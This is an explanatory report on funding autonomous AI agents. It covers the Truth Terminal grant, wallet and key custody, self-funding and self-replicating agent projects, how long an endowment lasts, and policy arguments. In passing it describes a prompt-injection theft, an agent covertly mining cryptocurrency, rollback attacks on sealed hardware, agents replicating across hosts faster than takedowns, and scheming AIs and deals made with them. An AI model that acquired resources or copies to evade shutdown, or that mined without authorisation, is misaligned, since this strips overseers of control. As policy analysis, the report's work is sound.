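# Whether and how people can be prevented from giving money or resources to autonomous AI agents

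## What giving money or resources to an AI agent means

An autonomous AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts through software over many steps without a person approving each one. Such agents run on rented computers, use logins and, with the right software, send and receive cryptocurrency. People have begun to fund them, usually to get a job done but sometimes with no job in mind. Anyone who wants to prevent the second kind of funding must be able to say what happened when a person "gave" money to an agent, which is surprisingly hard in the best-known case.

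### The Truth Terminal grant

In July 2024 Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, sent $50,000 in bitcoin to a wallet address on the X account of Truth Terminal, a chatbot. Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, had made the chatbot by further training Llama, an openly available language model, on conversations with another model, Claude.

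Andreessen and the bot had been negotiating in public. According to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*, the bot posted that it refused to be bought, so Andreessen proposed a "grant instead of an investment" and asked what it needed. It listed "a CPU to call my own", $10,000 to $15,000 for "AI tunings" and $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security", in case its ability to make money failed. Andreessen called the terms acceptable and paid, without getting a share in anything or a promise of work in return.

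Unlike a bank account, a bitcoin wallet has no account holder. Anyone who knows its private key, a secret number that authorises spending, can move the money, and nobody else can. MDZ's *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet*, a colourful retelling in an Argentine outlet, says the bot first posted an address it had made up. Coins sent there would have been lost permanently, because nobody held its key. In this version, Ayrey created a real wallet, gave the bot's software access to it and corrected the post.

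Other accounts conflict with the part about access. IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal*, an entry in a crypto encyclopedia, describes a bot that could produce only text and memes and could not trade. The better evidence is a post reproduced in the entry, in which Ayrey wrote that he managed the wallet himself and would move it to a trust or something similar.

The bitcoin soon became the smaller part of the holdings. In October 2024 an anonymous developer launched GOAT, a memecoin (a token that people trade mostly as a joke and a bet) based on a running gag in the bot's posts, and the bot endorsed it. *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024) puts GOAT's valuation at $300 million, and a profile in the online magazine Pirate Wires puts it at $1.3 billion after a further rise. Those figures count every GOAT token in existence, while the bot's own allocation was worth over a million dollars, according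 to Agnew in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*.

People sent the bot more tokens. After crypto traders found a log that described a token called SCOOP, with an allocation for the bot, somebody promptly created SCOOP and sent the bot its allocation. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal’s largest holding* valued the allocation at more than $7 million that morning. MDZ puts the bot's total earnings at $66 million. These figures are rough, because a large holder who sells a memecoin drives its price down. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025) reports that Ayrey and a financial committee discussed this problem in January 2025 and then sold part of the bot's Fartcoin, another memecoin, privately to an anonymous buyer.

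That month Ayrey also set up a foundation. *Truth Terminal Foundation Brings Independent AI to Crypto* (Pandey, 2025) reports that a review had found him legally responsible for the bot's wallet, intellectual property and operation, and that he transferred all three to the foundation, which can hire a team and buy processors. ChainCatcher describes the foundation as a short-term solution on the way to making Truth Terminal an autonomous entity. In the meantime, the bot enters into contracts with the help of human custodians, according to Pirate Wires. MDZ wrote in 2026 that the bot cannot spend any of its fortune. This is true of the software alone, but the people at the foundation can spend the money, and a human committee carried out the Fartcoin sale.

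### Who received the money

Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024) called the popular version of the story fake news. Ayrey personally controlled the bot, modified its code and could shut it down at any moment, so on this view Andreessen had knowingly given the $50,000 to Ayrey. The journalist Burt Helm described the gift more mildly, as an apparent attempt to help fund Ayrey's project.

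Protos is right about control. Ayrey told Agnew that he selects among branches of the bot's output, and he has said that he filters its posts before they go out. Protos's claim about what Andreessen knew is less well supported, because it doesn't quote him on the point. His firm's summary calls the bot autonomous and says that he decided to grant "it" the money, but that is also weak evidence, because he was plainly enjoying the joke.

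The operator of an agent is the person or firm that runs it and can normally stop it, in this case Ayrey. A legal person is a human or an organisation that the law allows to own property, make contracts and be sued. Title is ownership that the law recognises, and only a legal person can have it. Control is the practical power to spend or use something. Truth Terminal had no title to the bitcoin because it was not a legal person, and no control over it because Ayrey held the wallet. The most famous gift to an AI was therefore in practice a gift to Ayrey, who had undertaken, half seriously, to treat the bot's wishes as a mandate.

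Suppose Ayrey had put the private key where only the bot's software could use it and had destroyed his own copy. (Some technical ways of doing this work much better than others.) A court would still have looked for a human owner, but whatever it decided about ownership, the coins would have moved only when the software signed a transaction. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that control of cryptocurrency generally depends on possession of the keys, not on verified identity. An agent can therefore control assets it does not own, and a law that denies it ownership does not remove that control.

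Another reason to doubt claims of autonomy is that they attract buyers. In April 2026 a law firm filed a class action in a federal court in New York over the token of ai16z, a project later renamed ElizaOS. The complaint alleged that the project had posed as a venture fund managed by an independent AI while its founder, Shaw Walters, and other insiders controlled it. Cryptoast's *ElizaOS* (2026) reports that the project settled with all the money it had left. Walters called the demand ridiculous and said that he could not afford to fight it, so the allegation was never tested in court. Still, people need to know who holds an "autonomous" fund's keys before they can conclude who received what.

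### Budgets, payments and endowments

People use the same words, "giving money to an agent", for acts that have little in common.

Ordinarily, giving an AI agent money means giving it a budget. For example, a firm lets its travel-booking software spend up to $2,000 on staff flights. The software controls the money for a while, but it spends it on the firm's task, and any unspent money still belongs to the firm. Qu and colleagues place such agents on the lowest of their four levels of independence. A human sponsor supplies the accounts, computing power and means of payment, and can end the arrangement by revoking the agent's credentials.

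A payment is made in exchange for something. A customer who pays an agent for a translation, for example, has no further claim on the money once the translation is delivered. The fee usually goes to the agent's operator. But if the agent's software holds the key to the receiving wallet, the agent controls the fee, and the resulting balance looks the same as one that came from a gift.

An endowment is money or other resources that someone puts under an agent's control for its own use, without requiring the agent to spend them on the giver's tasks. "Its own use" means only that nobody has specified what the resources are for, beyond perhaps keeping the agent running. The term applies whether or not the agent has wants.

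Some arithmetic shows why endowments matter. Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as one that can get and spend the resources it needs to keep running without continuing human participation. To pay its own way, such an agent has to satisfy the condition

E[R] ≥ C,

where E[R] is its expected revenue over some period and C is everything it costs to run over the same period: model calls, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. In April 2026 the paper found only limited evidence that agents could manage this for long in realistic conditions. An agent with an endowment does not have to. If it starts with a sum W and runs at a loss, it lasts for W / (C − R), with R and C now measured per hour. Qu and colleagues cite reported operating costs of about one dollar an hour for some systems in certain configurations. At that rate, and with no revenue whatever, Andreessen's $50,000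 would last 50,000 hours, or about five years and eight months. An agent that makes heavy use of paid tools would burn through it faster. Even so, a moderately rich person can buy an agent years of operation that it could not have earned.

Some developers say they have already solved the problem of getting AI agents to earn money. In February 2026 Sigil Wen announced an AI that finances its own existence, improves itself and copies itself without human intervention, using x402, a payment protocol from the crypto exchange Coinbase. Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402 ?* attributes this claim to Wen and includes no financial accounts to support it.

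Some cases don't fit neatly into one of the three acts. A budget becomes something like an endowment if the firm that set it dissolves and nobody switches the agent off. A $10,000 fee for a single joke is nominally a payment but probably amounts to a gift. The people who sent memecoins to Truth Terminal asked for nothing in return, but many hoped for a mention that would raise the price, so the tokens closely resembled an advertising fee that nobody had agreed on.

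Endowments also differ in whether anyone can take the assets back. A giver who keeps a copy of the key can undo a mistake, and so can an operator who is able to shut the agent down and empty its wallet. If no one can do this, the transfer is final, and legislators have the most reason to consider banning this kind of endowment.

### What counts as a resource

Giving resources to an AI agent can mean giving it money, crypto tokens, compute or accounts, and for some agents money is a minor part of this. Tokens count even if they are nearly impossible to sell at the quoted price. Compute means processor time, whether the giver pays a cloud bill in advance or hands over credits. Lending an agent a verified name may help it more than sending cash, because even an agent with plenty of money depends on its host or on an account that requires a verified identity. Qu and colleagues treat this dependence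 as the choke point for agents that can already pay their way.

Resources also include devices. If the model is stored on a computer left running in a spare room, the agent can operate without a cloud provider's consent. The most far-reaching resource is control of a company or foundation, which is a legal person and can own things, hire people and sign leases while in practice taking its instructions from software.

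### Why people do it

Much of the giving so far has been for profit. Token makers sent Truth Terminal a share of their coins because its posts moved prices. Pirate Wires notes that this worked for Fartcoin, whose market value reached $2.4 billion in January 2025. Developers can also profit by releasing an agent that earns money and passes some of it back to them. Qu and colleagues expect such arrangements to appear before fully independent agents because someone gains from building them.

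The same paper mentions a different motive, the open-ended experiment, and compares it with the early days of Bitcoin and the free-software project GNU. Artistic motives overlap with this one. The newsletter brainwormsusa describes Truth Terminal as Ayrey's experimental art project. Ayrey has described treating the bot with dignity as a way of "culture bombing the future", meaning seeding the text that later AI systems will train on.

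Attachment is harder to measure. Ayrey told Agnew that the bot's early output included lines about not wanting him to delete it and feeling sad when he turned it off. In the same interview, he warned of a deep risk that people will come to feel such systems have a soul. Others go further and believe that AI systems have interests of their own. *Debate About AI Rights and Welfare Includes Concerns About Mental Health Risks* (Crouse, 2025) reports on an entrepreneur who founded an AI rights organisation after conversations with a chatbot. *We were asked to represent a sentient AI* (2026), by the English law firm Cripps, describes an enquiry from a person who claimed to act for a sentient AI and wanted lawyers to defend it against its creator. Nobody in either case gave money or resources to an agent, but both cases show that some people will spend time and effort on behalf of a machine, and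 such people could easily go on to give money.

People respond differently to a prohibition depending on why they give. Someone who funds an agent for profit will weigh the expected penalty against the expected return, and may well stop. But a person who believes the agent is a being whose survival depends on the transfer may give anyway, and it takes only one such person with the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet to make a transfer that can't be reversed.

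A legislator therefore needs to know whether the law can forbid endowing an agent without also forbidding people to give agents budgets or pay them for work and, if it can, whether the ban would stop the people who want to endow agents.

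## How control of money and compute passes to an agent

A $2,000 transfer to an agent can be a recoverable budget or an irrecoverable endowment, depending on what people can do afterwards. Someone may be able to stop the agent or get the money back, but these powers often belong to different people, and one can exist without the other. The technical route of the transfer largely determines who has them.

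### Cards and hosted wallets

A giver has the best chance of taking money back when it is given through the ordinary financial system. The giver connects a payment card or bank account to the agent's software and sets a limit of, say, $200 a month. The agent can charge the account, but the money in it stays in the giver's name. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) cites several products that let agents buy things for consumers this way. The giver can cancel the card, and the bank can block a charge and often reverse a payment that went to the wrong recipient. The limit caps the loss if the agent buys the wrong thing or obeys a malicious instruction hidden in a web page.

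Software can't open a bank account on its own, because banks ask for identity documents. In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) objects that everything an agent does ultimately depends on a human who holds the legal identity, the bank account or the keys. Xu wants to remove that dependence so that agents can become "economic peers" of humans. People who give money to an agent and might want it back have a reason to keep the dependence, because it leaves a human they can ask for a refund.

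With a hosted wallet, a company stores the private key to some cryptocurrency, and the agent's software sends the company payment requests. The giver hands over the credentials for making those requests. The company can refuse a request or cut off the credentials, so any money still in the wallet can normally be recovered. Marino and Juels count these wallets among the few points where anyone can control cryptocurrency. But the company can't recover coins that have already been sent, and it may go bankrupt or lock out the giver along with the agent.

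Irreversible payments matter because agents make expensive mistakes. Marino and Juels cite an agent named Lobstar Wilde that tried to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. Another agent, AIxbt, sent $100,000 worth of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, to an attacker who had slipped a command into its input.

### Keys that software can use by itself

An operator can also do this without the company, by creating a private key and storing it in a file on the server, where the agent's software can read it. The software and the operator can then both sign transactions, and the operator can empty the wallet or shut down the server. Anyone else who gives the agent money can do neither and must trust the operator, as Andreessen had to trust Ayrey. A hacker who gets into the server also gets the key.

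An agent can also be left in control of money when its operator dies. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design, describes a fictional family that has a death certificate, a will and a court order but no address to serve them on, while the dead father's agent continues trading. A blockchain's rules include no mechanism for informing the other computers on the network that a key's owner has died.

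A trusted execution environment also shuts out the operator. It is a sealed part of a processor, designed so that the machine's owner cannot read or change its contents. The agent's software starts inside it and generates its key there, so no person sees the key. The processor then issues an attestation, a signed statement about what it is running. According to Xu, an attestation can prove that the code matches an expected fingerprint, that the environment is genuine and that secrets such as private keys have not leaked. A giver can check the attestation before sending anything, whereas with an ordinary server the giver must trust the operator's claim that only the agent controls the wallet.

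*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes tee_hee_he, an agent whose software generated the credentials for its account and wallet inside such an environment on an Intel chip. Its makers built in a timed release that allowed a period for recovery. Sealing a key therefore doesn't have to make the money permanently inaccessible. Developers can write a release date or a return address into the code, but they must do so before sealing the key.

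*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the two fields, describes a weakness in the seal called a rollback attack. The machine's owner restores the sealed program to an earlier checkpoint, erasing everything its memory has recorded since, and can then feed the restored copy different inputs. In principle, an owner who can't read the key could rerun a decision this way until the agent made the payment the owner wanted. Engineers have built defences in which several machines jointly track the latest state, but the survey cites research that found the versions relying on a blockchain were often flawed.

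Transfers to a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that can hold and pay out coins, are the hardest to undo. Many computers run copies of the program, and once it is live, usually nobody, including its author, can alter or delete it. The giver can therefore get money back only if the code already provides for that. Errors in the code are also permanent. Hu and Fangting recall that stopping a single contract, The DAO, in 2016 required a disputed change to the rules of the whole network.

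Blockchains are badly suited to running large AI models, so a smart contract would more likely hold an agent's money than run the agent. It could, for example, release $500 a month to an address whose key the agent's software holds. In *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024), Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami describe a more ambitious contract that reproduces itself. They ran it in 2022 on a test network, where coins have no market value. Their stated goal was to create an artificial agent that lives for itself and is not a tool for humans.

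### Gifts of computing power

Compute is hard to place in this ranking because processor time can't be recovered once the agent has used it. A giver can pay a cloud bill in advance, hand over credits or lend a computer. The cloud provider can suspend the account, the giver may be able to reclaim unused credits, and someone who lends a computer can unplug it.

The main risk is that an agent may turn compute into money. Marino and Juels mention researchers at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, who found that an agent they were developing had opened covert network tunnels to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. An agent with donated server time and its own wallet could do the same, and a provider that cancelled the remaining credits would have no control over the coins already mined.

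Some developers want to do without cloud companies. In Xu's proposal, owners of graphics processors list their hardware and prices on a blockchain, agents bid from their own wallets, and smart contracts handle the payment. No single company could then close an agent's account. Parts of such a market already exist. Qu and colleagues give the example of OpenRouter, which sells access to language models for cryptocurrency.

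### Payments without a person

Card networks are a poor fit for agents. Xu notes that processors charge a minimum of about $0.30 plus a percentage, while a single query to a model may cost $0.001.

The payment standard x402 avoids this problem with stablecoins, crypto tokens that usually aim to stay worth one dollar and are usually issued by a company. It uses "402 Payment Required", a web response code from the 1990s that hardly anyone had used. The agent's software requests a page or service, the server returns code 402 with a price, and the software signs a payment and repeats the request. Nobody logs in or types a card number. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), introduced with a consortium of payment companies, is another open standard for agent payments that also covers stablecoins.

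In February 2026 Coinbase released a tool to "give any agent a wallet". In *Coinbase must be concerned I'm at risk of running out of material*, the crypto critic Molly White quotes a news summary reporting that AI bots could now hold funds, send payments and trade tokens independently. She then jokingly tells any AI reading the page that it will get the best possible return by transferring all assets to her. AIxbt lost its ether to a similar instruction that was meant seriously.

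All these tools can be used for budgets as well as endowments. A firm whose software pays for 10,000 database lookups a day needs them at least as much as a self-funding agent does, and individual payments look the same in both cases.

### Automaton and Spore.fun

Two projects combine these parts into agents that are supposed to cover their own costs. One is Conway Research's *Automaton*, which Sigil Wen announced in February 2026. Its documentation describes an agent that creates an Ethereum wallet on its first run, uses it to get access to servers and models, and starts work on a "genesis prompt" from its creator. The agent buys computing with stablecoins from a service called Conway Cloud, and no human has to set up an account. When its balance falls, it switches to a cheaper model and drops less urgent tasks, and it stops when the balance reaches zero. If it does well, it rents another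 server, funds a new wallet and starts a child agent there. Three built-in laws rank avoiding harm above survival, but the code is open source, so anyone can publish a copy without them.

A person installs the program, names it, writes the prompt and enters a creator address, although the documentation advertises an agent with "no human operator required". The creator can audit every change the agent makes to itself and can add to its funds with a typed command. Someone who runs the program on their own computer can presumably also copy the private key, since the program generates it there.

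There is little independent evidence that the agents support themselves. According to *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* (Christopher, 2026), nobody had yet verified that Conway Cloud worked at any meaningful scale. Christopher also points out that x402, agent wallets and the "heartbeat" (a timer that wakes an agent at intervals to look for work) already existed. Wen's contribution was to combine them under the rule that the agent must earn enough to keep running.

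In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), Wen said that thousands of automatons were running and that they used up the server credits he loaded, $1,000 at a time, within minutes. He said he had maxed out his personal credit cards. He was vague about which ways of earning money worked, arguing that a successful agent, like a successful trader, keeps its methods to itself. At that point Wen was paying at least part of the agents' running costs.

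One of them, called Fortune Cat, supposedly wrote a report on its finances, *Surviving as an AI Agent* (Tiphis). The post claims more than 230 hours of operation on Conway Cloud, a remaining balance of about $7.61, and a total of 371 child agents, none still running. It lists "revenue models that actually work" but gives no revenue figures. It ends with a wallet address for tips, which lets readers send money directly to the agent.

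The other project, Spore.fun, began in 2024. Marvin Tong of Phala Network, a company that works on trusted execution environments, designed it to have agents compete and reproduce. Each agent has its own wallet and social media account and issues a token to raise money. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), an agent can produce two children once its token's total valuation reaches 500,000 (presumably dollars). People who hold the parent's token then vote on what the children will be like, so humans keep some influence over the next generation even though the keys are held in sealed hardware.

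Hu and Fangting summarise an earlier study by Hu, which documented agents surviving or dying out under market pressure. Some agents exploited quirks of the platforms they used. Descendants came to behave differently from one another, and they diverged ideologically after exposure to social media alone. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) emphasises that markets and online attention, rather than a preset benchmark, determined which agents survived.

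Spore.fun's agents still lack a dependable income. Qu and colleagues note that most agents of this type depend on a single source of income, typically memecoins. People buy an agent's memecoin hoping to resell it at a higher price, so the agent's income lasts only as long as buyers expect the price to rise.

### How long an endowment lasts

An agent breaks even when its expected revenue covers its operating cost. This is harder for an unreliable agent, which also pays for its failed attempts. Evidence on revenue is scarce. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which a leading agent succeeded on only 2.5% of freelance jobs, although newer models may well do better. They also cite a developer's claim that an agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 within a week. Averaged over every hour of the week, that is about $1.19 an hour, more than the dollar an hour that some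 systems reportedly cost to run. But the claim covers only one week, and the cost of writing the posts is unknown.

The dollar figure is also somewhat suspect because MiniMax, an AI company, reported it for its own M2.5 model under certain configurations. An experiment from March 2026 provides a rough check. *$600 to Live*, a post in the name of the agent sami openlife, reports that the agent started with a thirty-day budget of $600 and the instruction "Live freely". The creator thus allowed $0.83 an hour, but actual use could be far higher. Another post in sami's name reports that a five-minute heartbeat consumed 85% of the budget while the agent mostly found nothing to do.

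Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* reports that a Japanese research team gave six agents $600 each and that only one kept going. That agent's money was an endowment in the strict sense, because nobody had assigned the agent a task, although its creator could still shut it down. The source is a vendor's blog, and according to the post, the sample is tiny and the methods have not been peer reviewed.

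A dollar an hour is therefore plausible for a cheap model and an agent that uses it sparingly. A better model could cost much more. The Fortune Cat post puts the saving from switching to smaller models at about 90%, which implies that the larger model cost roughly ten times as much. The table divides a gift the size of Andreessen's by the agent's hourly loss.

| Cost per hour | Revenue per hour | How long $50,000 lasts |
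| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 | none | 5.7 years |
| $1 | $0.60 | 14.3 years |
| $1 | $0.90 | 57 years |
| $10 | none | 6.8 months |
| $10 | $0.90 | 7.5 months |

An endowment keeps an agent running longest when the agent's revenue almost covers its costs. Revenue of $0.60 an hour, half of what the blogging agent supposedly made, would keep the cheap agent running more than eight years longer. Even $0.90 an hour would keep the expensive one running only a few weeks longer. These figures assume that costs stay fixed and that the endowment keeps its dollar value, which is optimistic for bitcoin and unrealistic for a memecoin. But model prices have been falling, which would make the money last longer.

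Reserves matter even to an agent whose revenue equals its costs on average. Its revenue fluctuates, so a long enough run of bad weeks will eventually exhaust any finite balance. A large endowment delays this. The agent can also spend the money on copies of itself, but the money then runs out sooner: ten copies that each cost $1 an hour and earn nothing would use up $50,000 in under seven months.

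### Who can still switch it off

This arithmetic doesn't help an agent whose host shuts down the server. Allen and colleagues make this objection to the common claim that a crypto wallet makes an agent autonomous. They distinguish intelligence autonomy, a system's ability to act on what it perceives and learns, from execution autonomy, its resistance to tampering and shutdown. A wallet provides automation rather than either kind of autonomy. It lets the software pay without waiting for someone's approval, which a conventional payment company can also do.

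The objection is correct about nearly every agent described so far. Automatons that run on Conway Cloud depend on it, and so do their child agents. A sealed processor protects the key from the machine's owner, but the owner can still cut the power.

It is less decisive for agents that can move. Qu and colleagues distinguish four levels of agent. At the first, an agent depends on a human sponsor for everything. At the second, it holds money and covers its costs but still depends on a single host or account. An agent with an endowment is in much the same position, except that it doesn't have to earn anything.

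At the third level the agent can rent new servers, copy its keys and memory to them and resume work without human help. Shutting down one copy then achieves little. The group persists as long as

λ_spawn > λ_takedown,

where λ_spawn is the rate at which new working copies come online and λ_takedown the rate at which people remove them. At the fourth level the agent also revises its own methods and code when platforms change their rules. The authors acknowledge that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet. But some infrastructure for spreading an agent across many hosts does: Marino and Juels describe a partnership between ElizaOS and Oasis, a blockchain network of trusted execution environments, that lets developers run agents there. Allen and colleagues themselves list "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining AI with cryptocurrency.

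The developer's choice of wallet affects who can recover money from a group of agent copies. Qu and colleagues describe a design in which all copies draw on one wallet that the developer set up, so the developer can cut off their funding by emptying it. In another, each copy keeps a private wallet and passes part of its surplus to a shared one. If every copy has a fully independent wallet, the developer controls none of the money.

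Even a successful shutdown may not be permanent. Hu and Fangting note that an agent on blockchain infrastructure freezes when it runs out of money, and that anyone can revive it by topping up its wallet. Shutting down an agent also doesn't return its assets. If the only key is inside a sealed processor, with no backup and no release date, switching the machine off for good stops the spending but leaves the coins inaccessible to everyone, including the person who gave them.

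## Reasons for and against restricting such transfers

The first reason to restrict giving money to AI agents is that an agent with its own money doesn't shut down when people stop paying for it. Most software does shut down this way, for example when a company abandons a project and the card on the cloud account expires, so nobody has to decide that the program is dangerous.

### Agents that outlast their operators

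Qu and colleagues worry that an agent that buys its own computing power will keep running after its operator loses interest or disappears. They argue that being profitable in one narrow field, or only some of the time, could be enough to keep it running. An endowment would cover its costs when it wasn't earning enough.

Running for a long time is not harmful in itself, though. The agent sami spent most of its $600 waking at intervals and finding nothing to do. The argument needs a reason to expect that a long-running agent will turn harmful. Qu and colleagues argue that an agent trying to maximise revenue may discover that spam or phishing earns more than legal work, and that, unlike ordinary malware, it can refine its methods as it sees what succeeds. They expect safety training to reduce this drift but not eliminate it.

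The concern that the need to earn will push agents towards crime doesn't apply well to agents that have been given ample funds. An agent with five years of running costs in its wallet doesn't need to earn, so it is under less pressure than a poor one.

An endowment does give an agent money to spend up front, including on people. Qu and colleagues mention RentaHuman, a platform through which agents can hire humans for physical tasks, and imagine an agent recruiting couriers to distribute drugs, though they report no case of this. Hiring people takes money, and a gift is an easy way for an agent to get it.

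### Who pays for the damage

When an AI system causes harm, courts look for a responsible person or company. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 Florida case in which a federal judge let a product liability suit proceed against a chatbot's developers after a teenager's suicide. Assigning responsibility is harder if an agent has spent two years changing its own code and starting copies of itself. It may then behave very differently from what the developer released, but the victim must still connect the harm to a particular human.

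AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) describes the same gap but argues against state laws that bar AI systems from legal personhood, partly because a future court might need to hold an AI system responsible when no human is clearly at fault.

One reply is that people harmed by an agent can usually sue whoever gave it money or resources. A legislature could make givers liable even if they were not careless. This would help a victim only if the giver is identifiable, alive and solvent.

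Restricting transfers can also hurt people whom an agent has harmed, because they are better off if the agent has money that a court can reach. Qu and colleagues suggest a limited legal status under which an agent could be sued, fined and made to carry insurance, and authorities could freeze or seize its funds. They would also keep the people who enabled or profited from the agent liable, so that those people could not use its legal status to avoid responsibility. Concern for victims is therefore a reason to keep an agent's assets within a court's reach, rather than to keep the agent poor. A court cannot reach bitcoin whose only key is inside a sealed processor, but it may be able to reach a stablecoin balance that the issuer can freeze.

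### Mistakes and crimes that nobody can undo

Marino and Juels argue that cryptocurrency makes agents dangerous in three ways that a bank card doesn't. What they call "autonomy" means that no bank can halt the agent's payments or close its account. "Anonymity" means that investigators may be unable to tell which agent committed a fraud, or whether an agent was involved at all. "Automaticity" refers to smart contracts that pay as soon as a condition is met, so strangers will work for an agent without trusting it or knowing what it is.

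In one example, an operator tells an agent to increase its crypto holdings however it sees fit. The agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract, bets the proceeds on the deaths of politicians and posts a bounty for killing them. Even if someone shut the agent down, the contracts could keep collecting from victims and offering the bounty.

This scenario is invented, and the real incidents they list are much less sinister. They also concede that cryptocurrency is easier to control than its reputation suggests. Exchanges can check identities when people convert coins into ordinary money, stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, and public ledgers help investigators. Criminals get around some of these controls with lax exchanges and with mixers, services that obscure where coins came from.

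The agent in the example had an operator and an instruction but never received an endowment, which is the main difficulty for a rule about endowments. A company's trading bot can also make irreversible payments, and the remedies that Marino and Juels propose, such as spending limits, wallets that require a human signature, and tests before release, apply to budgets as well as endowments. An irrecoverable endowment makes the problem worse because it removes the person who might have noticed the first bad payment and prevented the second.

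### Wealth and human control

The most far-reaching worry is that AI systems could become rich enough to escape human control. AI Frontiers describes how a highly capable system might build up wealth or political power by owning property, making contracts and running companies. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) support property rights for AI systems but accept that a system could spend its money on data and computing power to improve itself, or on weapons and influence.

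One argument against restricting such transfers is that money makes little difference to a weak system, because people can still control it. On this view, a system that needs only a little money to become dangerous was never weak, because it could also have got the money by persuading people to help or by copying itself across the internet.

This is not a strong defence of gifts, because restricting them would make it harder to persuade people to hand over money. The better reply is that even the highest estimate of Truth Terminal's earnings, $66 million, is far too small to threaten human control of anything much, and that people hold the money. The worry is about much more capable systems, or about very large numbers of agents whose holdings grow without supervision.

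### Property as a reason to keep the peace

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, think that letting AI systems own things would make people safer. They have in mind future systems that match human abilities and pursue goals their makers did not intend. Under current law such a system is company property. Its owner would have good reason to shut it down or reprogram it, and the system would have reason to resist. They model the conflict as a game with these payoffs:

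| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each side gets a higher payoff by attacking, whether the other side attacks (1,000 instead of 0) or not (5,000 instead of 3,000). Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. A treaty wouldn't help, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

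Courts can, however, enforce contracts for small trades. Suppose an AI system designs a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and each side gains 3. Attacking could gain either side 5,000, but it would end the trading. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking. The system needs property rights as well as contract rights, since otherwise its owner could take what it earned.

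The calculation treats a gain in the distant future as equal to a gain today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later gains would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but with their numbers this isn't so. If each trade is worth only a fraction δ of the one before it, an endless series of trades is worth

3 / (1 − δ),

which is more than 5,000 only if δ is greater than 0.9994. A party that discounts by more than 0.06% per trade would do better by attacking a peaceful opponent, however long the trading could continue. With daily trades that limit corresponds to a discount of about 20% a year, which is fairly generous. With weekly trades it is about 3%. A risk that the other side will attack first has the same effect as a discount. The payoffs are only illustrative, but trade has to be frequent or valuable enough, and not merely long-lasting, to keep the peace.

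Salib and Goldstein also acknowledge that trade stops helping if humans have nothing left to offer, or if an AI system becomes so powerful that it would lose almost nothing by attacking. Even in the favourable version of the game, each side will attack if it expects the other to. This is one reason Salib and Goldstein want to grant AI systems rights early, as a sign of good faith that involves some sacrifice. A law that barred AI systems from ever holding property would send the opposite signal.

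But the argument gives little support for endowments, because it relies on exchange, which leaves both sides better off, whereas a gift only moves resources from one side to the other. Salib and Goldstein would also attach duties to the rights, and would not include a right to reproduce or to comprehensive privacy. AI systems might have to disclose how they use computing power, and the law could forbid them to invest in weapons and political influence or to improve themselves without human oversight. An automaton that rents servers for its child agents, or a sealed agent with a pseudonymous wallet, would have wealth without being bound by these duties, and no court could easily fine it.

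### Paying AI systems to cooperate

Some safety researchers want to pay AI systems to reveal that the systems' goals conflict with ours. *Making deals with early schemers*, a post by researchers including Julian Stastny, considers AI systems that conspire against people but are too weak to have a reasonable chance of taking over. Such a system may have no good options, so it might accept the payment, though a more powerful system probably wouldn't. Learning about this conflict could be very valuable to a developer about to build the more powerful system.

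Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* estimates that paying about ten cents a day could be enough for AI systems that prefer a small, reliable reward to a gamble on seizing power, although it gives practical and moral reasons for paying more. If an agent costs a dollar an hour to run, ten cents covers six minutes, so payments of this size could hardly make it independent.

Nobody knows whether current models want anything in the sense that a deal requires. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* notes that such deals are hard to discuss without treating the AI as a creature with preferences. The AI must also believe the offer. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* explains that this is difficult because AI systems are poorly placed to check what people tell them.

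A broad ban on giving resources to AI systems would make developers' promises to those systems less credible. A developer who promised a system computing time for its own purposes could not lawfully keep the promise, and a system capable of bargaining would probably know this. A narrower ban on only irreversible transfers would still remove the most convincing way to compensate a system.

Restricting transfers does conflict with making deals with AIs, but deals don't have to depend on irreversible payments. Forethought expects credibility to come from a long record of paying small sums. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends deals that people can verifiably complete soon instead of long-term promises. For instance, a developer could provide computing time immediately and keep the ability to stop the machine. A law could also exempt small, supervised payments.

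### Ordinary commerce and the interests of AI systems

The most immediate reason for caution is that a rule against putting money under an agent's control would prohibit a travel-booking budget as well as a wallet with no owner. Businesses want software that can buy things, and Qu and colleagues expect agents to make online work faster and cheaper to coordinate, though they also expect freelancers' wages to fall somewhat.

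Targeted rules can also be ineffective. AI Frontiers suggests that legislators worried about AI power could ban only specific things, such as AI access to bank accounts or the stock market. Such a ban would heavily burden ordinary commerce but barely affect irrecoverable endowments, which generally use cryptocurrency because it doesn't require a bank account.

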